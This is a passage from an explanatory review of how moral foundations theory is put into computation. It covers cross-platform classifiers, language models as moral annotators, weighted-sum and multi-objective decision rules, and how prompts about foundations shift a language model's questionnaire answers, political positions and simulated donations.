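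Classifiers often do much worse on a platform they were not trained on. Trager and colleagues trained BERT on one collection and tested it on the other, with these F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Foundation | Twitter to Twitter | Reddit to Reddit | Reddit to Twitter | Twitter to Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.58 (equality), 0.37 (proportionality) | 0.35 | 0.34 |
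| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Performance fell most on fairness. The Reddit classifier had been trained on equality and proportionality as separate labels, so Trager and colleagues counted a tweet as fairness if the classifier gave it either one. The classifier was usually right when it applied a label, but it found only 23% of the fairness tweets. Twitter annotators evidently used "fairness" for things that the two newer labels do not cover.

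F1 scores varied by topic even within Reddit. The score for authority was 0.51 on comments about American politics but 0.20 on comments about French politics. For care, it was 0.72 on comments about everyday life and 0.43 on comments about French politics.

### Asking a general language model

A general language model can label text from instructions alone. In tests by Trager and colleagues, two small models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, did much worse at this than a trained BERT. But *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the instructions make a large difference. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to judge all five foundations in one request, and its F1 on the Reddit comments was 0.43 for authority and 0.38 for sanctity. An earlier study that asked GPT-4 about each foundation separately had reported 0.21 and 0.14. Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasons gave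 no significant further improvement.

To find out why, they again asked about one foundation at a time, but told the model which of the other four it had already found. This worked about as well as asking about all five together, which suggests that the model uses each label as a clue to the others. These clues improve accuracy but could also make the foundations seem more closely connected than they are, so labels produced this way are poor evidence about whether loyalty and authority are separate.

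Mformer remained better on the kinds of text it had been trained on, but MoVa did better on most others. Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini on 30,000 of Mformer's examples, then compared it with Mformer and with an untrained GPT-4o mini given the MoVa instructions. The untrained model scored highest in 12 of 20 comparisons, which covered five foundations in each of four new collections of text. Training on only 50 or 300 examples often made GPT-4o mini worse. The untrained model could also label liberty, which Mformer had not been trained to do, and made only one mistake on the vignettes. Good instructions are therefore a better starting point than a specialised classifier for a designer who expects new topics or may add a foundation later.

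Chen and colleagues used their method to check the MFQ itself. It linked four of the 30 questions to two foundations each. The statement that the main principle behind a government's laws should be to treat everyone fairly scored 1.00 for fairness and 0.99 for authority. The question may measure both, or the model may have given it a high authority score because it mentions government, as a dictionary would. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on the label for any single text without human checking, and consider totals over many texts more reliable.

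### Whether models label better than people

Skorski and Landowska compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 human annotators on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. They asked each model to mark every foundation as true or false in JSON, a standard text format with named fields that programs can read.

They did not take a majority vote as the truth. Instead, they used a Bayesian method, which estimates how reliable each annotator is and uses this to calculate the probability of each label. Suppose 20% of tweets express care. Ana notices 80% of them, while Ben and Carl each notice 40%, and all three wrongly mark 5% of the other tweets. Ana marks a tweet as care, and Ben and Carl do not. The two possibilities have these weights:

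- The tweet expresses care: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0576
- It does not: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0361

The probability of care is 0.0576 ÷ (0.0576 + 0.0361), or about 61%. A majority vote would have rejected the label. The real program is not given the annotators' reliability in advance, so it estimates their reliability and the true labels together.

By this standard, the models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of moral texts correctly marked and the share of other texts correctly left unmarked. On Twitter, Claude scored 90% for sanctity and 80% for authority, while the average annotator scored 67% for both. But GPT-5 mini, which they tested only on the news passages, scored close to the human average for authority, loyalty and sanctity.

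Most of the difference came from missed labels. Across the collections, people missed 52.7% of the labels that the method classed as correct, and the models missed 19.4%. The models also added more false labels, 16.1% against 10.1% for people. Some individual results were far from these averages. Claude missed only 7.2% of the care tweets but marked 35.8% of the other tweets as care. Suppose 300 of 1,000 tweets express care. Claude would find 278 of them and wrongly mark 251 others, so nearly half of its care labels would be false. The average annotator would find only 149 but wrongly mark 48. A researcher searching for possible cases of cruelty might prefer Claude's labels, but they would badly inflate a count of how often people mention care.

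The models also did less well at deciding whether a text had any moral content. On Twitter they ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles of annotators. On Reddit, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked at the 14th.

Skorski and Landowska argue that people overlook moral content that the models correctly detect. They gave an independent expert a selection of posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert agreed with the model in most cases. In one post, a commenter urges someone to report a stolen cat to the police. No annotator marked any foundation, but Claude marked care for the worry about the cat, fairness for the theft and authority for the appeal to the police. In another, about a therapist who broke a patient's confidence, Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity on the grounds that confidentiality is sacred.

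These explanations are plausible, but it is easy to think of a plausible link between almost any complaint and almost any foundation. The annotators may have missed the connection to authority, or they may have seen that calling the police is the usual response to theft. One expert's judgment of selected cases is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The method also assumes that each text has one correct set of labels. If a religious annotator sees purity in a tweet about marriage and a secular one does not, at least one of them is mistaken under Skorski and Landowska's calculation, whereas Ren and colleagues try to predict both answers. Most of the 23 Twitter annotators could therefore be missing purity as Skorski and Landowska measure it while still accurately reporting their own reading of the tweets.

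## Foundations as weights in a decision rule

To judge an act, a program needs a person's foundation profile, a description of the act in the same five terms, and a rule for combining the two. The simplest rule multiplies each of the person's weights by the matching number for the act and adds up the results. Caticha and Vicente (2011), in *Agent-Based Social Psychology*, built a simulated society on this rule to explain why liberals and conservatives have different profiles. Their agents only grade issues as acceptable or unacceptable and never choose between actions, as most designers of a value model would need them to do.

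### A verdict from two lists

Each agent has a moral vector J, which lists its weight on each of the five foundations. Each issue has an issue vector x, which lists how the issue bears on each foundation. The agent's verdict is

h = J·x = (J for care × x for care) + … + (J for sanctity × x for sanctity)

h is positive if the agent finds the issue acceptable and negative if it does not, and its size is the strength of the opinion. Caticha and Vicente scale both vectors to a length of one by dividing each number by the square root of the sum of that vector's squared numbers, so h lies between −1 and 1. They do this to avoid suggesting that one agent could be more moral than another, so someone who scores 5 on every foundation has the same J as someone who scores 1 on all of them.

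Suppose a soldier deserts on a holy day to nurse a sick stranger. A programmer might decide that this strongly upholds care, has nothing to do with fairness, and violates loyalty, authority and sanctity to different degrees, and write x as (0.7, 0, −0.4, −0.5, −0.3). Its length is already 0.995, so scaling hardly changes it. Lena's questionnaire scores are 4.5 for care, 4 for fairness, 2 for loyalty, 2 for authority and 1.5 for sanctity, which gives a length of 6.82. Her verdict is

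h = (4.5 × 0.7 + 4 × 0 − 2 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.3) ÷ (6.82 × 0.995) = 0.90 ÷ 6.79 ≈ 0.13

Tom has the same score on every foundation, so each of his weights is 0.447. His verdict is about −0.22, which means he disapproves of the deserter, while Lena mildly approves.

Their disagreement depends as much on the programmer's five numbers as on their own. Each of the last three rows of this table changes one entry in x for a reason a sensible person might give.

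| How the programmer sees the desertion | x before scaling | Lena | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | (0.7, 0, −0.4, −0.5, −0.3) | 0.13 | −0.22 |
| It also puts his comrades in danger, so it does less for care | (0.4, 0, −0.4, −0.5, −0.3) | −0.08 | −0.44 |
| It leaves others to do his share of the fighting, which is unfair | (0.7, −0.3, −0.4, −0.5, −0.3) | −0.04 | −0.34 |
| Nursing the sick is a good way to keep a holy day | (0.7, 0, −0.4, −0.5, 0.3) | 0.27 | 0.04 |

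Lena and Tom disagree only in the first row. They both condemn the soldier in the next two rows, and both approve in the last. A programmer could therefore settle their disagreement by changing one number, and the output would not show that anyone had changed it.

Caticha and Vicente let each agent read an issue a little differently, but then assume that these differences are small enough to ignore. That may be reasonable in a model of a whole society, but it removes a kind of disagreement that Kurt Gray and his colleagues consider central. If people mostly disagree about who gets hurt, they differ in x (how they read the issue) and not in J (how they weight the foundations).

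### How the agents influence one another

The agents learn from their neighbours' opinions. When agent i hears agent j's verdict on an issue, the program updates i's moral vector:

new J = old J + ε × F × x, scaled back to a length of one

Here ε sets the size of the step. F is j's verdict if the two agents disagree, and δ times j's verdict if they agree. The parameter δ controls how much an agent learns from opinions that confirm its own, and ranges from 0, where the agent learns only from disagreement, to 1, where it learns equally from agreement and disagreement.

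Suppose Lena hears Tom condemn the deserter, and ε is 0.5. They disagree, so F is −0.22, and the program subtracts about 0.11 times x from her vector. Her weight on care falls from 0.66 to 0.59, her weight on authority rises from 0.29 to 0.35, and her approval drops from 0.13 to 0.02. If Tom had approved with a strength of 0.22, Lena's approval would have stayed at 0.13 with δ = 0 and risen to 0.24 with δ = 1.

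The idea for δ came from a brain-recording experiment by David Amodio, John Jost and colleagues. Volunteers got into the habit of responding to a frequent signal, then had to withhold that response when a rare signal appeared. Liberals showed a stronger brain response than conservatives to the conflict between the habit and the need to stop. Caticha and Vicente took this as a sign that liberals are more at ease with new information and that conservatives prefer confirmation.

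The main simulations simplify the model further by having the 400 agents exchange opinions on a single average issue instead of separate ones. This average issue, the Zeitgeist vector Z, stands for the surrounding culture. Another parameter, α, represents peer pressure. When α and δ are both low, the agents' moral vectors point in unrelated directions. When either rises far enough, the society crosses a threshold and the vectors start to align with Z. The overlap J·Z measures how closely an agent matches the culture, with 1 being a perfect match.

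Caticha and Vicente compared these overlaps with questionnaires from 14,250 Americans, supplied by Haidt. For the real data, they defined Z as the average vector of the conservative and very conservative respondents. The average overlap was 0.825 for people who called themselves very liberal, 0.932 for moderates and 0.979 for conservatives. (If Z weighted all five foundations equally, Lena's overlap would be 0.92, between the averages for slightly liberal people and moderates.) They then fitted δ so that simulated agents matched each group's average. More conservative groups needed a higher δ. They concluded that differences in how people learn, amplified by social contact, could produce the different moral profiles of left and right.

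The questionnaires support this less than the close match suggests. Nobody measured the respondents' δ, so the match shows only that some value of δ reproduces each average. Comparing respondents with Z also favored conservatives, because Z was their own average. Caticha and Vicente made one prediction without fitting it to the data: overlaps should vary less within groups that have a high δ. The standard deviation was 0.084 among very liberal people and 0.026 among conservatives, as predicted. But an overlap can't exceed 1, so a group that averages 0.979 has little room to vary, whatever its members' learning style.

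A follow-up paper, *Moral foundations in an interacting neural networks society* (2013), found that the 14,250 profiles contain a one-dimensional structure associated with political affiliation, and that it looks similar whether one plots the five scores or all 30 answers. A second, *For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?* (2015), classified simulated societies as liberal or conservative by their statistical similarity to questionnaire data. If one dimension captures most of the difference between left and right, a program that only needs to predict political affiliation may gain little from using five numbers instead of one. The full profile matters more for issues like the deserter, where the verdict depends on which foundations are involved.

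### Why the arithmetic does not define "care"

J and x both have length one, so h is the cosine of the angle between them. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change that angle, so every verdict stays the same.

One such rotation moves each number one column to the right, with the sanctity number moving to the care column. Lena's scores become (1.5, 4.5, 4, 2, 2) and the issue becomes (−0.3, 0.7, 0, −0.4, −0.5). According to the column names, Lena now cares most about fairness, and the soldier's kindness to the stranger is an act of fairness that violates care. The sum is still 0.90 and her verdict is still 0.13. Other rotations blend the columns. For example, the program could replace care and fairness with one column for their combined strength and another for the difference between them, and it would again get 0.13. Learning doesn't reveal the change either, because each update only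 adds a multiple of x to J. If the program also rotates Z, the whole society has the same history under the new column names.

Caticha and Vicente acknowledge this, calling their theory "semantically neutral" and saying that it can't explain how the foundations differ. Yet they also rotate Z so that its five components are equal, and then interpret an agent's overlap with Z as the effective number of foundations the agent relies on. This interpretation depends on the choice of axes. In a culture whose Z pointed only towards care, an agent with an overlap of 1 would match its neighbours perfectly but rely only on care.

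The meaning of "care" therefore has to come from outside the equation, from the questions that produced J and from the person who wrote x. J and x must use the same categories in the same order. If the program shifts the columns of x but not those of J, Lena's verdict changes from 0.13 to −0.01, with no error message. Scores with the same name can also measure different things. A text classifier's care score for a news story about the deserter estimates how likely the text is to express care, not how far the act upholds care.

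### Reward weights for a simulated jury

Fifteen years later, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) used almost the same calculation to choose an AI system's answers. Rachel Freedman, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted such systems to keep up with changing social values without expensive retraining. In her design, a jury of simulated people ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule determines the winner. The full system would learn from people's choices the dimensions on which they disagree, but Freedman's demonstration used the six MFQ-2 foundations instead.

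Each candidate answer has six ratings from −2 to 2, and a juror's reward for it is the sum of those ratings, each multiplied by the juror's weight for it. Freedman set the typical weights by hand for groups from three centuries. Unlike questionnaire scores, they can be negative. A typical sixteenth-century traditionalist weights authority and purity at 1.2 and equality at −1.0, while a typical twenty-first-century progressive weights care and equality at 1.2, authority at −0.4 and purity at −0.6. When the question was whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, an answer saying that heaven set man over woman gets a reward of 7.2 from this traditionalist and −3.6 from this progressive. An answer demanding the same rights without conditions gets −4.0 from the traditionalist and 5.1 from the progressive. The sixteenth-century jury voted for the first answer, and the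 twenty-first-century jury voted for the second.

Freedman acknowledges that such results largely follow from the weights she chose. Her method for recovering weights is more useful to a designer. Each simulated juror chose one answer from each of 20 pairs, with some random error, and the program estimated the juror's weights from those choices. In each century's group, the estimated weights ordered 86% to 91% of pairs of new answers the same way as the true weights. The same method could replace a questionnaire for estimating a real person's J, and the weights would reflect how that person chooses when foundations conflict.

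Freedman had two fresh instances of the language model Claude Opus 5 supply the ratings, which play the part of x. Their ratings were identical 93% of the time, but two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and the same model had also written the answers. One answer, which called witches the Devil's servants and traitors to the king, was meant to uphold purity to some extent, but both instances rated it 0 for purity.

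The weights also don't determine how to combine different people's judgments. When Freedman mixed jurors from all three centuries, the traditional answer on women's rights won most often under two voting rules, while an answer that would give the vote to women who had worked in wartime factories and hospitals won most often under two others.

### Keeping the rewards separate

Addition is only one way to combine foundations. Three alternatives come from systems not based on moral foundations, so applying them here is a thought experiment.

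One comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is usually a single number, but *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that receive a list of rewards, one for each objective, and use a scalarising function to turn the totals into one number for comparison. If that function is a weighted sum, the calculation has the same form as Lena's verdict. Other functions can lead to different choices.

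Suppose the soldier has three options, scored from 0 to 10 for care and loyalty. Staying at his post scores 0 for care and 10 for loyalty. Deserting scores 10 and 0. Fetching a medic and hurrying back scores 4 and 4.

| Scalarising function | Stay | Desert | Fetch a medic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 for care and 0.3 for loyalty | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 for each | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Two-thirds of the lower score plus one-third of the higher | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
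| Square root of care × loyalty | 0 | 0 | 4 |

No weighted sum can select the medic option, because either staying or deserting scores at least 5 whatever the weights. All three of the soldier's options are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that weighted sums can find only the parts of the frontier that bulge outwards, and the medic option lies in a dent between staying and deserting.

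The last two rows use functions that Vamplew and colleagues discuss as ways of being fair to several people, but apply them to foundations instead. The third row assumes that a 4 for care and a 4 for loyalty are equally good, which no questionnaire establishes. The fourth row avoids that assumption, since doubling every care score would not change the ranking. But it doesn't work with negative scores, because an option that violates two foundations would get a positive product.

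Vamplew and colleagues stress that a program must apply a non-linear function to the total scores, not to the scores at each step. Someone who spends the morning on care and the afternoon on loyalty has served both, but a function that multiplied the two scores each hour would give zero every time.

To use this approach, a designer would need a reward function for each foundation, which assigns a number to everything the program might do. The numbers must also make sense when added over time, so enough small acts of rudeness to an officer would count as much as a mutiny. Most existing methods work efficiently only with a few objectives, and most research uses two to four, so five or six foundations are more than usual. The advantage is that a program can learn strategies for different weightings in advance, then use someone's profile to pick one without retraining.

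### Thresholds on duties

A weighted sum allows a large enough gain on one foundation to make up for any loss on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to this feature in AI training, because a high helpfulness score can offset a severe safety violation. Minimum thresholds prevent this kind of offsetting.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an eldercare robot that uses thresholds to compare actions. The robot has six actions, such as reminding a patient to take medication or notifying an overseer, and seven duties, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. It reduces its situation to yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medication. From these facts, it calculates a whole-number score for each action on each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative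 if it violates it. It then compares the actions in pairs. One action is preferable to another if the difference between their scores on each duty reaches a certain minimum.

With foundations as the duties, a rule might prefer action A to action B if A is at least 2 points better on care and no more than 3 points worse on loyalty. Suppose deserting scores 2 on care and −2 on loyalty, and staying scores −1 on care and 2 on loyalty. Deserting is 3 points better on care but 4 points worse on loyalty, so the rule does not prefer it, and would not even if deserting were 30 points better on care. The rule doesn't prefer staying either, since staying is worse on care. The designer would need to add another set of minimums to cover this case.

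The robot's minimums come from ethicists' judgements of example cases. A learning program starts with minimums so low that every case passes. It then raises them until the rule rejects all the cases in which the ethicists preferred the other action, but still accepts those in which they preferred the action being tested. If one set of minimums can't do this, the rule can contain several sets, and an action needs to meet only one set.

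This would suit foundations in one respect, because experts only have to judge cases and nobody has to state a general exchange rate. But Liao and colleagues use cases where ethicists agree on the verdict and on how far each action satisfies each duty. Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory largely to explain disagreement, so a designer would probably need a separate set of cases for each moral community and would have to decide who belongs to which.

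### Values as logical constraints

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write each value as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A plan either satisfies a formula or doesn't, with no degrees in between. They define a moral conflict as a situation in which no possible plan satisfies every value.

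A designer could write loyalty as "the soldier is always at his post" and care as "the soldier eventually nurses the stranger". If the stranger is ill in a distant village, no plan satisfies both, so the program can detect and report the conflict. A weighted sum would give a number near zero, which could also mean that the issue had no moral content.

Grandi and colleagues resolve conflicts between values by assigning them to priority levels. The program compares plans on the top level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. Within a level, it can prefer a plan that satisfies every value the other plan does and at least one more, or it can prefer the plan that satisfies more values. Counting is risky with foundations because the result depends on how many formulas the designer writes for each one. Suppose the designer adds "he never disobeys an order" for authority and "he breaks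 no oath on a holy day" for sanctity, all on one level. Staying then satisfies three values and deserting satisfies one. If the designer splits care into three formulas, because the stranger also needs food and company, both plans satisfy three.

This approach asks the most of a foundation. A designer would have to replace a readiness to react with explicit rules, and each rule would treat a five-minute absence from the post and a permanent one as the same violation. The advantage is that anyone can read the rules and object to them. (Ontology encodings, which store the foundations as formally defined concepts and relations, fall outside the scope of this comparison.)

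### Whether foundations trade at a fixed rate

A weighted sum fixes the exchange rate between foundations. With Lena's scores, one unit of care always offsets 2.25 units of loyalty (4.5 ÷ 2), whether the issue is desertion or cheering for a rival football team. But Lena never agreed to that rate, because the questionnaire asked about care and loyalty separately. She could rate both as extremely relevant without having decided which should take priority when they conflict.

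Research on real trade-offs has often had the same gap. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* points out that earlier studies typically subtracted one questionnaire score from another, or traded a single foundation against something non-moral, such as money. The taboo survey by Graham and colleagues used money. According to PsyPost (2010), its 8,193 participants could say they would break a taboo for free, for sums from $10 to $1 million, or "never for any amount of money". Fairness violations were the most taboo overall, with an average answer close to $1 million.

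A weighted sum can't represent "never", because with any finite weight, enough money would outweigh the objection. A program that coded "never" as one step above $1 million would treat a refusal as a high price. Some people who tick "never" might still agree if the alternative were bad enough, but money was the only inducement in the survey.

One response is to rank foundations strictly, as Grandi and colleagues do with their priority levels. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how to train programs this way. The program maximises the most important reward, then uses the next one only to choose among the strategies that do equally well on the first. Few people hold any foundation so absolutely. If loyalty ranked first, the soldier would stay at his post however many strangers were dying, as long as leaving was even slightly disloyal.

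Experiments suggest that many people do strike compromises. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people which way of resolving a dilemma was morally right. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, explain that the dilemma set civilians' lives against soldiers' lives, and that participants could sacrifice some civilians to save more soldiers, but fewer than the maximum possible. Many chose these middle options. Their judgements also satisfied a demanding consistency test from economics, which roughly requires that a person's choices never form a cycle.

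People can make consistent trade-offs without using a fixed rate. Suppose each civilian sacrificed saves three soldiers, up to a limit of ten civilians. A person who gives constant weights to the two groups should sacrifice either ten civilians or none, because every sacrifice makes the same trade. Someone who chooses four must give more weight to each additional civilian, or less to each additional soldier. A program can imitate this by taking square roots before adding. With equal weights, the soldier's three options would then score 3.2 for staying, 3.2 for deserting and 4 for fetching the medic. This evidence is only indirect for foundations, because both sides of the dilemma concern people's lives. People may treat a conflict between care and sanctity differently.

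The relative importance of two values may also depend on the situation. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, criticise a system that ranks its values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise can matter more than someone's welfare. They say most philosophers accept such reversals. Their objection also applies to constant weights, which fix the relative importance of each value across all situations. They also doubt that moral reasons can always be added up.

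Units smaller than a foundation might help. Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Saarland University, 2025), describes a delivery robot that attaches duties to particular facts. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on a narrow bridge is a reason not to push past. When the robot can't fulfil both duties, it follows a priority order learned from feedback that a human or automated judge gave on earlier cases. A designer could use the same method to rank rescuing a drowning child above keeping a promise, and keeping a promise above cheering up a bored friend, even though the rescue and the cheering up both belong to care. The program would need an order for every pair of reasons that might conflict, and someone's five foundation scores would not be enough to supply it.

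## Telling a language model which foundations to follow

A weighted sum requires someone to turn every case into numbers. A designer can skip that step by describing the foundations in a prompt and having a language model apply them. The value model is then a short text that anyone can read and edit, although nobody can calculate in advance what verdict it will produce.

A prompt that tells a model which foundations to follow may lead it to mention a foundation in its reasons, answer a moral questionnaire differently, or make different decisions. Designers usually want to change decisions, but researchers have mostly measured reasons and questionnaire answers.

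### What the prompt contains

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) uses a prompt that defines six foundations in one line each. The prompt tells the model to imagine being the main person in a scenario and believing in these foundations. The model must discuss the scenario in terms of the foundations and choose a label such as "support" or "oppose". The prompt then describes an ethical theory, such as deontology, which judges acts by moral duties and rules, and asks the model to check whether its answer still stands.

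| Foundation | What the one-line definition covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Kindness, protecting others from harm | Whether failing to help counts as harm |
| Fairness | Justice and reciprocity | Whether to divide rewards equally or by merit |
| Loyalty | Commitment to a group or community | Which group, if someone belongs to several |
| Authority | Respect for hierarchy and legitimate leaders | Which leaders are legitimate |
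| Sanctity | Purity, self-discipline, moral cleanliness | What counts as impure |
| Liberty | Defending freedom against excessive control | How much control is excessive |

These definitions keep each foundation's virtues but omit its evolutionary problem, triggers and emotions. Models' training text probably includes descriptions of the theory, so they may fill in some of these details, but the designer can't tell which ones. The prompt also calls for careful discussion rather than quick intuition. It doesn't weight the foundations, so Lena and Tom would get the same prompt despite their different profiles.

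*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two other kinds of prompt, both without definitions. One tells the model that it strongly endorses or rejects a named foundation. The other gives the model the six MFQ questions for that foundation, with answers that all agree or all disagree, and presents those answers as the model's moral orientation. The filled-in questionnaire is more concrete, but it has the questionnaire's flaws. For example, the version that endorses care also agrees that it can never be right to kill a human being, the statement that lowered Maya's care score.

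### Reasons that mention the foundation

Getting a model to talk about a foundation is fairly easy. Yuan and colleagues gave their prompts to 12 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.2, and asked for opinions on political statements and a one-sentence reason for each opinion. GPT-4o rated samples of these reasons from 1 to 5 for how clearly they drew on the foundation. When the models had a filled-in questionnaire and answered for themselves, their reasons averaged 4.4 for care, 3.9 for fairness and authority, and 3.5 for loyalty and purity.

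But GPT-4o received only the name of the foundation and the reason, not the political statement or the model's opinion on it. A high rating therefore shows that the reason sounds like care, not that care led to the opinion. The model could have given its usual answer and then justified it with a sentence about compassion, much as Haidt thinks people do.

### Questionnaire answers

A single sentence in the prompt can also change a model's profile. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* with DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3 from before ChatGPT. They asked it each MFQ question 50 times, took the most common answer, and compared its profile with those of real people by adding up the differences on the five foundations.

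With no political prompt, DaVinci2's profile was 4.0 points from the liberals' profile in the 2009 paper by Graham, Haidt and Nosek. When the prompt said "You are politically liberal", the distance fell to 2.5. The corresponding conservative prompt instead increased the distance from real conservatives, from 1.2 to 2.4. With this prompt, the model put much less weight on fairness than real conservatives do. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that it had learned a caricature of conservatism.

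They also looked for sentences that would raise one foundation's score relative to the others. For authority, the best sentence they found was "You believe in traditional roles." For purity, it was "You believe that some people are more important than others", which they had written for authority. It raised the purity score more than "You believe in purity" did. They found no sentence that raised fairness without also raising care. When they put random passages of dialogue from books before the questionnaire, DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores barely changed, but its care and authority scores varied more.

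Political labels are still an unreliable way to set a profile. In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) told 12 open models that they were politically and ethically liberal, moderate or conservative, and gave each version the MFQ 50 times. The prompt didn't mention foundations, so the models had to infer them from the label. Repeated answers to the same question varied more with a label than without one, especially for moderates. The liberal versions were also closer to real liberals (an average distance of 0.67) than the conservative versions were to real conservatives (0.97).

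For at least eight of the 12 models, the "moderate" version was closer to the conservatives in the 2009 paper than the "conservative" version was. A designer who wanted the profile of a typical American conservative might therefore have done better to ask for a moderate. The exact distances are uncertain because Münker's example prompt gives a scale from 0 to 5 but tells the model to reply with a number from 1 to 5, which discourages answers of 0.

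### Political opinions

Yuan and colleagues did the reverse, setting the foundation and measuring the models' political positions. They used the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place people on an economic scale from left (−10) to right (10) and a social scale from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (10). The table shows the average position of the 12 models after they received a questionnaire that rejected or endorsed each foundation.

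| Foundation | Rejecting: economic | Rejecting: social | Endorsing: economic | Endorsing: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.96 | −0.34 | −4.80 | −4.00 |
| Fairness | 1.26 | −0.40 | −5.27 | −4.29 |
| Loyalty | −3.60 | −4.21 | −1.79 | 1.15 |
| Authority | −4.06 | −4.50 | −1.16 | 2.31 |
| Purity | −2.72 | −3.21 | −2.11 | 1.62 |

The directions match the pattern in American surveys. Endorsing care or fairness goes with left-wing and libertarian answers, and endorsing the binding foundations goes with more authoritarian ones. Not every model followed the average. Endorsing authority made 11 of the 12 models more authoritarian, but at least three did not become more libertarian when they endorsed care.

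Yuan and colleagues measure the effect of a foundation as the difference between a model's scores when told to endorse it and when told to reject it. For care, the difference is 5.76 points on the economic scale. A designer would more often want to compare endorsing care with getting no moral instruction. That difference is probably much smaller, because most of the models were already on the left and libertarian side without any moral prompt. Much of the 5.76 points probably comes from telling them to reject care. Instructions to endorse authority move the models further from their usual answers than instructions to endorse care do.

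Some of the political statements also closely resemble the questions in the prompt. The MFQ has an item on whether chastity is an important virtue, and the political test has one on whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral. Both also cover gender roles, with an MFQ item on whether men and women have different roles and a political test item on whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. A model could get many authoritarian points by carrying its assigned answers over to similar statements.

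This can't be the whole explanation, because prompts that only named the foundation moved the models in the same directions. For authority, the difference on the social scale was 9.12 points with the name alone and 6.80 with the questionnaire. The name may work because the models have learned that people who value authority tend to be conservative. In that case the models are reproducing a known correlation, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether moral intuitions cause political views in people. The panel studies by Hatemi and his colleagues gave reason to doubt that they do.

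The role given to the model also changes the size of the effect. Yuan and colleagues asked the models to predict the answers of someone with the given moral profile, and then to act as a political strategist choosing positions to attract such a voter. The effect of authority on the social scale was 6.80 points when the models answered for themselves, 7.53 when they predicted the person's answers, and 9.28 when they acted as the strategist. A campaign that used foundation profiles to choose its messages could therefore treat its voters as more extreme than they are.

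### A donation to Save the Children

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether the sentences that changed DaVinci2's questionnaire answers would change a decision. In a simulated conversation, a charity employee asked the model to donate to Save the Children. If it agreed, it could choose a hypothetical donation of $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250. The researchers repeated the conversation 20 times for each prompt and calculated the average donation.

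| Instruction | Foundation it raised | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| "You do not like to cause harm." | Care | $88.09 |
| "You believe in traditional roles." | Authority | $97.71 |
| "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | Fairness | $108.07 |
| "You believe that some people are more important than others." | Purity | $112.45 |
| "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | Loyalty | $144.87 |
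| None | None | $92.66 |

The model gave 39% less with the care instruction than with the loyalty instruction. This is surprising if the label "care" describes what governs the model's behaviour. A child in need is the original trigger for care, so an appeal for children should suit that foundation better than any other request would. Loyalty to one's country gives no obvious reason to support an international charity.

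The wording may explain the result. "You do not like to cause harm" is about avoiding harm, and refusing to donate does not obviously cause any. The loyalty instruction mentions sacrifice, which could encourage generosity towards anyone. Abdulhai and colleagues had also tried "You are a kind person" and "You are a nurturing person" on the questionnaire, and either might have led to larger donations. But they chose one sentence per foundation, based on its effect on the questionnaire, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the foundation from the effect of the words. They would have needed to test several sentences that raised the care score by similar amounts. If donations varied widely among those sentences, the score would not reliably predict the model's behavior.

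The care instruction may have had no effect on giving, although the 39% figure also makes it sound as if care reduced it. Compared with no instruction, the care instruction lowered the average by only $4.57, well within the paper's margin of ±$34.64. The loyalty instruction raised the average by $52.21, which accounts for more than nine-tenths of the gap between the two.

Political labels produced another mismatch. All three instructions for the binding foundations raised donations compared with no instruction, but "You are politically conservative" led to an average donation of only $23.93 because the model usually refused to donate. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and cite research in which American conservatives gave more to charity than liberals.

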